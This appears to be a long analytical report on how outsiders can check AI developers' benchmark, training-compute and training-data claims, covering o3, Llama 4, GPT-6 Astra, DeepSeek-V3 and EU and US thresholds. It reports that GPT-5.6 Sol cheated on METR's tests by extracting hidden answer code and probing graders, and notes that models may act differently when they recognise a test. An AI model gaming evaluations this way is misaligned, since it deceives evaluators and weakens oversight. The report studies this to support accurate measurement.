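Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the o3 score in a December 2024 livestream. He said that every other model on offer scored below 2%, and that o3 got over 25% internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings", BusinessGhana reported. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training.

Epoch suggested that its result might be lower because OpenAI used a better harness or more test-time compute, or because the problems differed, since OpenAI's set had 180 and Epoch's had 290. The problems alone can't explain the gap if the newer set included all the older ones. A model that solved 25% of the original 180 would have solved 45, so it would have scored 15.5% on the full set even if it failed all 110 new problems. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, which is about four times its standard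 error (the typical size of random variation in a result).

The best evidence that the model had changed comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks and tested both versions. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December preview scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark with limited compute and 88% with much more. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the preview and that customers could not get as much test-time compute as the preview used. An OpenAI employee, Wenda Zhou, said the company had optimized the released version for speed and real-world use, so benchmark results might differ.

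None of this shows that Chen's statement was false. He mentioned the unusual compute settings, and the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. The two tests took place under different conditions. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, sensibly advised readers to check version numbers rather than give up on benchmarks. OpenAI would have told a half-truth if it had used the 25% figure to sell the April model without explaining that the preview was a different model, because customers would assume that two models called o3 were the same.

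The way Epoch and OpenAI presented the benchmark is a better example of a half-truth. FrontierMath was supposed to contain only "new and unpublished" problems, as Fortune (2025) noted, so that no model could have seen them in training. The problems were unpublished, but OpenAI, whose model achieved the record score, had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to the solutions, except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing.

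Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was funding the work. When Epoch did announce the partnership, it didn't mention OpenAI's ownership of the problems or its access to solutions, and it later acknowledged that it should have communicated more clearly. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders can't check whether it complied.

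### Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. LMArena converts the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

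In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, better than GPT-4o and just below Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Users soon noticed that the released model behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard. Meta had submitted a variant called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which wrote longer, livelier answers full of emojis, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

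In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the variant was customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review, changed its policies and added the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta replied that it had been experimenting.

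Meta's claim is the clearest half-truth among these cases. Voters did give the experimental variant a score of 1417, and Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* quotes a report in The Verge that Meta admitted in fine print that the tested version was not the public one. But Meta used the score to promote a model that had not received it. The disclosure might not help Meta much under consumer law, since the FTC's policy statement on deception warns that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim.

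### The best of 27 scores

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private models on the Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, plus 16 on its separate vision leaderboard. Google had 10 private models on the main Arena. The Arena did not require developers to publish every score, so a developer could test many variants and publish only the best result.

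Chance alone then inflates the published score, as in the earlier example of the best of eight results. Suppose 27 variants have the same true rating, and each measured rating differs from it by a random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest measured rating will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the true rating. The bias grows slowly with the number of tests, from about 0.6 standard errors for the best of two to 2.25 for the best of 50.

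Singh and colleagues obtained a realistic value for the standard error by submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the Arena. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with 95% confidence intervals of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that error, a developer that published only the best score from 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points. The model would then appear likely to win 53% of its contests against an equally good rival. This is a small advantage, but Arena ratings are so close together that four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

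In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argued that the two copies' intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise when it picks the best of many scores. LMArena had a stronger criticism of a simulation by Singh and colleagues, saying that the size of the gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They mention a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

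LMArena estimated a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the best of 50 scores is 2.25 standard errors too high, this implies a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 27 would gain about 10 points. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how precisely the Arena measures each variant before the developer chooses one. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the Arena.

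LMArena also pointed out that the bias disappears as new votes come in. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until it had collected another 2,000 votes after release. This is a good remedy for lucky scores. LMArena also defended private testing as a way for developers to find their best model, which isn't misleading if they then release that model. Two versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap may have reflected a real difference in quality. The defence doesn't apply to Meta, which released a different model from the one that had scored well.

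A re-test that scores lower than the original can be evidence that the developer reported only its best run. By the same calculation, a developer that runs one test and reports the result will overstate the true score by at least two standard errors about 2% of the time, compared with about 46% for a developer that reports the best of 27 runs. If the re-test is precise enough to reveal the true score, an excess that large is therefore about 20 times as likely under selection. It is still not proof, because about two in every 100 honest developers would be expected to have scores that inflated, and only records of every test run would show whether a developer had selected its result.

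Missing results can also make a score selective. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at its high setting, the model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. The puzzles it answered quickly tended to be the easier ones. Because the results for the other 63 are unknown, the score on the full set could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize disclosed the 82% but kept it off its leaderboard.

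### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The largest recent difference between two scores for one model came from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games whose rules and goals the model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

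| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting changed the score by only about three points. The 99.9% is the best of six results, but their average is 98.3%, so selective reporting would be a trivial complaint here. The harness mattered far more. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

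OpenAI had argued for such a change before it released Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI said tests without the two settings do not reflect how the model performs for customers, because its products use both.

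ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses itself, so the evidence for the effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's own reporting, although a developer that looks for a better harness after seeing a low score has an interest in the result. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. That is a good reason not to rank companies by the 99.9% score, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to buy OpenAI's product.

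Both scores are accurate for their conditions. The misleading claim compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published this comparison without a caveat. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large gain but 37 points smaller than the one in the headlines. OpenAI gave the 99.9% at the top of the Japanese version of its launch announcement without naming the harness, which made the mistake easy to make.

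### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

Two testers could use the same model, harness and tasks and still disagree because they score the results differently. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

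METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the tests that would grade its work. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

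| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all of them come from the same runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion was therefore not fully independent of OpenAI's own figures.

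METR published all three results, so nobody was misled. A developer that published only one of them without explaining the scoring rule would mislead readers by omission. The choice of scoring rule would also affect some companies' results much more than others'. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, found a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Counting cheating as success could barely raise GPT-6.2 Astra's score on such a test, but it might raise the other two models' scores substantially.

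None of the disputes over these frontier models has proved a developer's claim false. The case against Workado was simpler because the company apparently had no evidence that its text detector had ever reached the advertised accuracy on general text. OpenAI and Meta could cite a real test for each of their scores.

### When a score is too close to a safety threshold

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 24 hours or more. Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, so the data are compatible with a time horizon well above the threshold. This evidence would not be strong enough to support a developer's claim that "the model is below our threshold."

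The problem also arises with ordinary test scores. If a model solves 20 out of 100 hacking tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 13% to 29%, which includes a threshold of 25%. The tester would need about 300 tasks at the same success rate before the whole interval fell below the threshold. A second test of 100 tasks might well produce a score of 26% without either tester having made a mistake.

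A small, imprecise test benefits a developer whose rule requires safeguards only when testing shows that the model is above the threshold. If the rule instead requires safeguards unless testing rules out that the model is above the threshold, the developer has a reason to pay for more tasks. OpenAI used the second approach when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. After *Matrixx*, uncertainty alone would not excuse a developer for withholding a worrying result.

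### Why capability and safety claims invite opposite biases

A developer that wants to sell a coding model benefits from a high score on coding tests. On tests for hacking or help with biological weapons, a high score may require the developer to add safeguards, delay the release or restrict who can use the model. In that case, the developer benefits from a low score, which is the pressure Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

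The same methods can push a score in either direction. Suppose a model would solve 30% of an unlimited supply of hacking tasks. If its developer tests it 27 times, on 100 fresh tasks each, and publishes the lowest score, that score will average around 21%. This is below the 25% threshold in the earlier example, even though the developer has not invented any data. The developer could get a similar result by limiting the model to one attempt or by using a harness that does not retain its earlier work.

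METR's usual scoring rule gives no credit for tasks the model did not really solve. That is cautious for advertising a model but less cautious for assessing its safety. A model that breaks into the grading system fails the programming task while demonstrating a skill that matters for cybersecurity. Readers therefore need to know which decision the score is meant to inform.

To check whether an advertised score is accurate, a re-tester should copy the developer's conditions as closely as possible. If the developer claims that its model can't do something dangerous, the re-tester should also try better harnesses and allow more attempts, because an attacker would do the same. A higher score under these conditions would not prove that the developer misreported its own result, but it could refute the conclusion that the model is safe.

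Developers can also have reasons to report high scores on dangerous capabilities. Security companies may want to buy a model that is good at hacking, and a developer can attract attention by calling its model dangerously capable. If a developer quotes a high cyber score to customers and a low one to regulators, comparing the two documents would be a good first step in an investigation.

### Contamination

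Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or answers. The model can then score well from memory, and repeating the test exactly will produce the same inflated score. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the training data for the o3 preview had included 75% of the dataset for the first ARC-AGI benchmark. ARC Prize reports its main results on a semi-private set of puzzles, so those answers were not necessarily in the training data, but the model had trained on the same type of puzzle. The released o3 had not trained directly on the dataset, which may account for part of its lower score.

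Training on similar questions can raise a model's benchmark score substantially. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much the same training would help on the Arena itself. The result is still evidence that a model can score higher on a benchmark by learning its style.

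The usual check for contamination is to compare scores on questions the developer has seen with scores on questions it hasn't. Epoch held out 50 FrontierMath problems for this purpose, but a sample of 50 can detect only fairly severe contamination. If an uncontaminated model scores 25% on the 250 problems for which OpenAI has the solutions, its score on the other 50 could easily be 13 points higher or lower by chance. OpenAI also receives the held-out questions, so in principle it could have mathematicians work out the answers.

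Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, in which case a repeat test may simply reproduce the misleading behaviour.

### Unreleased models and private questions

Outsiders can re-test only the models they can use. Nobody outside OpenAI can now check whether the December preview of o3 scored over 25%, because the company never released it. Meta never released most of its 27 private variants either, so outsiders cannot re-test those. METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release only because OpenAI gave METR access under a confidentiality agreement.

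Keeping test questions private also makes results harder to check, because readers cannot repeat the test and have to trust the result. But if the tester publishes the questions, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident. Even private questions are not fully secret, because testing a model over the internet means sending them to the company that runs it.

OpenAI also controls which other evaluators can see the FrontierMath problems it commissioned. Epoch may test any company's models on these problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. Another institute that wanted to check Epoch's score for o3 on them would have to ask OpenAI for access, even though OpenAI's own claim was in dispute.

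## What outside estimates show about training and compute claims

Outsiders cannot realistically repeat a large training run to check how much computing power it took, because that would cost millions of dollars and require data that developers keep private. Instead, they estimate the total from whatever the developer has published about the model or the chips. These estimates can expose a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten, but they are usually too rough to show whether a model close to a legal threshold is on the side its developer claims.

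### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the chips multiply each parameter once and add the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

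*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission, explains that when a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, N should include only those active parameters. The formula leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the formula's estimate is about 6% too low.

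The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. It never reaches 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60%, so someone who knows everything else but guesses the utilisation could misestimate the training compute by up to a factor of three.

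The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate training compute from either chip usage or model size and training data. In one of the annex's worked examples, "Model H" has one billion parameters and took 370,000 chip hours to train. The Commission made the normal-looking assumption of 50% utilisation and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For the second method to give the same total, the model would have needed 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. More likely, the chips ran well below 50% utilisation, or the hours included other work, such as running a second model to help train the first. The developer could have reported its chip hours and parameters honestly and still left readers with two very different totals.

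### DeepSeek-V3

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to use both methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model-based estimate is therefore 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹², or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

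DeepSeek also reported 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s for this main stage of training, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Utilisation is this rate divided by the chip's peak speed, which depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An H800 is about twice as fast in the 8-bit format FP8 as in the 16-bit format BF16.

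| Assumed format | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 35% |
| FP8 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 17% |

DeepSeek used a mixture of formats, with FP8 for much of the heavy computation. The 35% figure is ordinary. The 17% figure is slightly below the usual range, but it is measured against a speed the chips could have reached only by doing everything in FP8, so it isn't a sign of misreporting.

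The number format matters much more to someone who knows only the chip hours. Assuming BF16 and 20% utilisation gives 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while assuming FP8 and 60% gives 1.1 × 10²⁵, six times as much and above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives the training compute as 250 billion operations per token, including the part that the shortcut leaves out. This raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the BF16 utilisation to 39%, matching the figure the paper reports for DeepSeek's own cluster. The paper also gives a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip hours, within about 0.1% of the original claim.

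This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek wrote in the technical report that each trillion tokens took 180,000 hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million hours. The company may have calculated the total from the speed instead of adding up its logs, in which case it would omit any time lost to interruptions. The figures also all come from DeepSeek. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, but outsiders can't verify the tokens or the hours. If the company had used twice as many tokens and hours and halved both figures in the report, the calculation would come out the same.

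The chips' top speed sets a minimum on the GPU-hours a training run needs. Even at full FP8 speed with no idle time, 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations would take an H800 about 520,000 hours. If DeepSeek had claimed 300,000 hours, outsiders could have shown that at least one of its figures was wrong.

### The $5.6 million figure

The best-known claim about DeepSeek-V3 is that it cost $5.576 million to train. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The total included 119,000 hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good answers. DeepSeek did not claim that this was the full cost of developing the model. In the sentence after the figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, it explained that the amount covered only the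 official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

Others often repeated the number without the exclusions. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, says DeepSeek-V3's training had "an estimated cost of $5.6 million" and doesn't mention the exclusions in that passage. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o as evidence that DeepSeek is cost-efficient. That comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same kinds of spending, and readers can't tell from the passage whether they do.

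Fact-checks can introduce new errors. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) includes an AI system's check of a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip hours to train. The system correctly found that this figure was a thousand times too high, but it wrongly described the $5.6 million training cost as a community estimate that DeepSeek had not reported. The human reviewer still marked the system's answer as right.

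DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $6 million alarmed investors in January 2025, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Critics said DeepSeek's real spending was far higher. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and said Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

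None of this contradicts what DeepSeek wrote. A company can own $1.6 billion of servers and use 2,048 of its chips for two months to train one model. DeepSeek encouraged a generous reading by stressing how "economical" its training was, but it also told readers what the $5.6 million figure excluded. An advertisement that presented $5.6 million as the cost of creating the model, without stating those exclusions, would have been a half-truth at best.

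### What counts towards the legal thresholds

DeepSeek-V3's 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well below both the EU's threshold and the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. For a model closer to a threshold, whether it crosses the threshold may depend on which computation the law counts. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

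| Counts towards the EU threshold | Need not be counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Reinforcement learning that changes the model's parameters | Training a separate model that scores the answers |
| Generating private synthetic data, even if the developer discards it | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a "teacher" model whose outputs this one learns to imitate |
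| | Failed experiments and research from which only people learned |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model has produced for training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. But if the developer keeps only one generated token in ten, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter for every token kept, more than three times as many as training on that token.

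Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 12 trillion tokens. The model-based formula gives 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If two trillion of those tokens are private synthetic data that a model of the same size generated and the developer filtered in this way, generating them adds 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU threshold, but even an outsider who knew the parameter and token counts would have estimated that the model was below it.

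Erben and colleagues would leave out most of the computation used to generate synthetic data, because developers can store the data and reuse it for other models, and because a finished dataset doesn't show how much material was thrown away. The Commission instead counts this computation, following a recital in the AI Act that names synthetic data generation. Excluding it would make totals easier to check, but developers could then stay under the threshold by shifting more of their computation into producing data.

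California's statute mentions reinforcement learning and fine-tuning but not synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a higher compute total under EU rules than under California's, and a difference between the two filings would not prove that either was false.

The European Commission counts operations in every number format equally when it totals training compute. An operation in the less precise FP8 format takes about half as long as one in BF16, so using FP8 can halve chip hours and rental costs without reducing the legally relevant total.

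A developer that doesn't disclose a model's training compute can affect the duties of another company that modifies the model. The modifying company normally takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁵, and a modification that takes 5 × 10²⁴ falls below it. But if the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission sets the limit for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which the same modification exceeds.

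### When a 30% error matters

The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, as long as the figure reflects the developer's best judgement. It also expects the developer to document its assumptions. Whether such an error matters depends on how close the estimate is to the threshold.

| Reported estimate (FLOP) | True total within the margin | Could the error change the model's status at 10²⁵? |
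|---|---|---|
| 3.7 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ to 4.8 × 10²⁴ | No, it is below either way. |
| 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Yes, it might really be above. |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.56 × 10²⁵ | Yes, it might really be below. |
| 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ to 5.2 × 10²⁵ | No, it is above either way. |

An error within the margin can change a model's status only if the reported estimate is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵.

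The 30% margin does not raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁵. A developer that expects to use 8 × 10²⁴ must keep monitoring its total and notify the Commission if it learns that the model will pass 10²⁵. It must also report its best estimate, not the low end of the range. If its engineers believe the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, then 8 × 10²⁴ is not its best estimate, even though the error is less than 30%. Outsiders cannot distinguish such a report from an honest estimate of the same figure.

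The margin is also only the European Commission's interpretation. According to its *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

California's law has no such margin. In the earlier example, a developer reported 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when its logs recorded 1.3 × 10²⁶. The true total was 63% above the reported one, far outside what the Commission allows. The error would hide the fact that California's law applied, but it would not change the model's status in the EU, because both figures are above 10²⁵.

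Outside estimates are rarely precise enough to show whether a developer stayed within 30%. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when the analyst has to guess some of the inputs, so an outside estimate of twice the developer's figure might only reflect a bad guess about utilisation. They propose that regulators ask for both calculations and treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold would be sensible for catching the most obvious cases, but a developer could report 5 × 10²⁴ for a model that used 4 × 10²⁵ without reaching it.

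### Epoch AI and closed models

Epoch AI, the institute that re-tested o3, also maintains a public database of training compute estimates. It uses developers' own figures where they exist and otherwise applies the two formulas to whatever inputs it can find. For some models it relies on press reports about chips or on benchmark results. It labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% ranges of about a factor of three, ten and 30 in either direction, respectively.

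A confident estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers a range from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵. If the same estimate is only likely, the range runs from 3 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold, to 3 × 10²⁶, which is three times California's threshold. These estimates are useful for tracking the industry's growth over several years, because errors for individual models can partly cancel out, but they are much less useful as evidence that a particular company reported a false total.

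Outsiders can roughly estimate GPT-4's training compute from a leaked chip count. According to press reports that Erben and colleagues cite, OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which have a peak speed of roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If training lasted two to four months, as leading runs usually do, and utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the total would be between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

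Models trained with more compute tend to do better on tests, so performance is another clue to how much compute a developer used. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. DeepSeek-V3 would have been an obvious candidate, because DeepSeek said it outperformed other open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which had used about 11 times as much compute. A model can seem unusually good for its reported compute because the developer under-reported or because its engineering was better, and regulators can't tell which from the score alone.

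Forecasts are even less certain. Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to project how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by various dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, the lowest bound of their confidence intervals was 25 models and the highest was 2,007. A regulator could not have used that projection to work out how many notifications were missing.

For closed models released in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, there appear to be no published estimates precise enough to test a claim about a threshold, and often there is no public claim to test. Developers of closed models seldom disclose the active parameters, tokens or chip hours that the formulas require. Reinforcement learning makes estimates harder still, because a company can use a large and unknown amount of compute on it after the main training run. In 2025, Erben and colleagues could name only DeepSeek as having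 detailed how it trained a reasoning model and divided the compute.

### Chip sales, power use and satellite images

A large data centre is hard to hide. Satellite images show its buildings and cooling equipment, power contracts indicate how much electricity it can draw, and companies often publicise how many chips they have. Meta, for example, said it was acquiring 350,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and xAI's cluster in Memphis had 100,000 of them by July 2024. Outsiders can use this evidence to estimate roughly how much computation a site could perform, but not how much of it went into a particular model.

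At 40% utilisation in BF16, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in 29. Over 100 days they could perform up to 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A satellite image would look much the same whether the owner used all of that compute for one very large model, divided it among ten smaller ones, or used most of it to answer customers' questions.

A developer's computing capacity is better evidence about its training claims when that capacity is small, because a small cluster can rule out large training runs. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would need 143 days at the same utilisation to reach the EU threshold and almost four years to reach California's. Outsiders could reject a claim that a company with only this cluster had trained a model using 10²⁶ operations in six months, but they would first have to know that the company had no second site and rented no chips from a cloud provider.

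Sales records leave the same gap, and a count of chips can also be misleading. The Hopper chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek included H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export restrictions. In BF16, an H20 has less than a sixth of the peak speed of an H800, so the computing power of 50,000 Hopper chips could vary greatly with the mix.

Electricity data are most useful for checking compute claims when they cover a single training run. If each chip, together with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip hours would have used about 3.9 gigawatt-hours. If a developer reported that much energy but only one million chip hours, the figures would imply 3.9 kilowatts per chip, which would call for an explanation. European officials can make this comparison because the AI Act requires developers to document a model's known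 or estimated energy consumption. The public usually sees at most the consumption of a whole site.

Cloud companies have billing and performance records that could link chips to a customer and sometimes to a training run. Erben and colleagues point out that a determined developer could split the work among several providers, and that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The records would also be less independent when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company.

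### Claims about training data

Outsiders cannot calculate which books a developer used, so researchers look for signs that the model has memorized them. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), Sruly Rosenblat, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss tested whether OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on paywalled books from O'Reilly's publishing company. The publisher had no licensing agreement with OpenAI, which had described its training data as publicly available material and data from partners.

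The researchers showed the model a passage from a book alongside three paraphrases and asked it to pick the original. They compared its success on books published before its training data ended with its success on later books, which it could not have seen. A randomly chosen paywalled book from the earlier group had about an 82% chance of getting a higher recognition score than one from the later group, where 50% would mean no difference. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, recognized the paywalled books much less well.

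This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o was trained on text from the books, but it doesn't show how OpenAI got it. Users may have pasted passages into ChatGPT, or somebody may have posted pirated copies online. The test covered only 34 books, and O'Reilly had a commercial interest in the result. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of recognizing the books, but that result is harder to interpret. Small models memorize less of their training data, so OpenAI could have trained it on the same text.

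## What experiments with cryptographic and hardware proofs show

A developer can, in principle, prove how it trained or tested a model without publishing the weights or the data. Researchers can now prove that a specific model with tens of billions of parameters produced a given output. Proofs of training are much less advanced, and the main experiments have used models small enough for a university lab to train.

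Most of these methods begin with a commitment, in which the developer runs a file, such as a checkpoint, through a hash function and publishes the resulting short string of characters, called a hash. Nobody can work out the file from its hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so the developer can't swap the checkpoint later without being caught. In the earlier example, a developer published an early checkpoint's score of 18% and released a model that scored 27%. If it had also published the hash of each version, readers could have seen that the score belonged to a different model. Checking how the developer trained the model, or whether the score is right, takes further evidence.

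### Re-running parts of a training run

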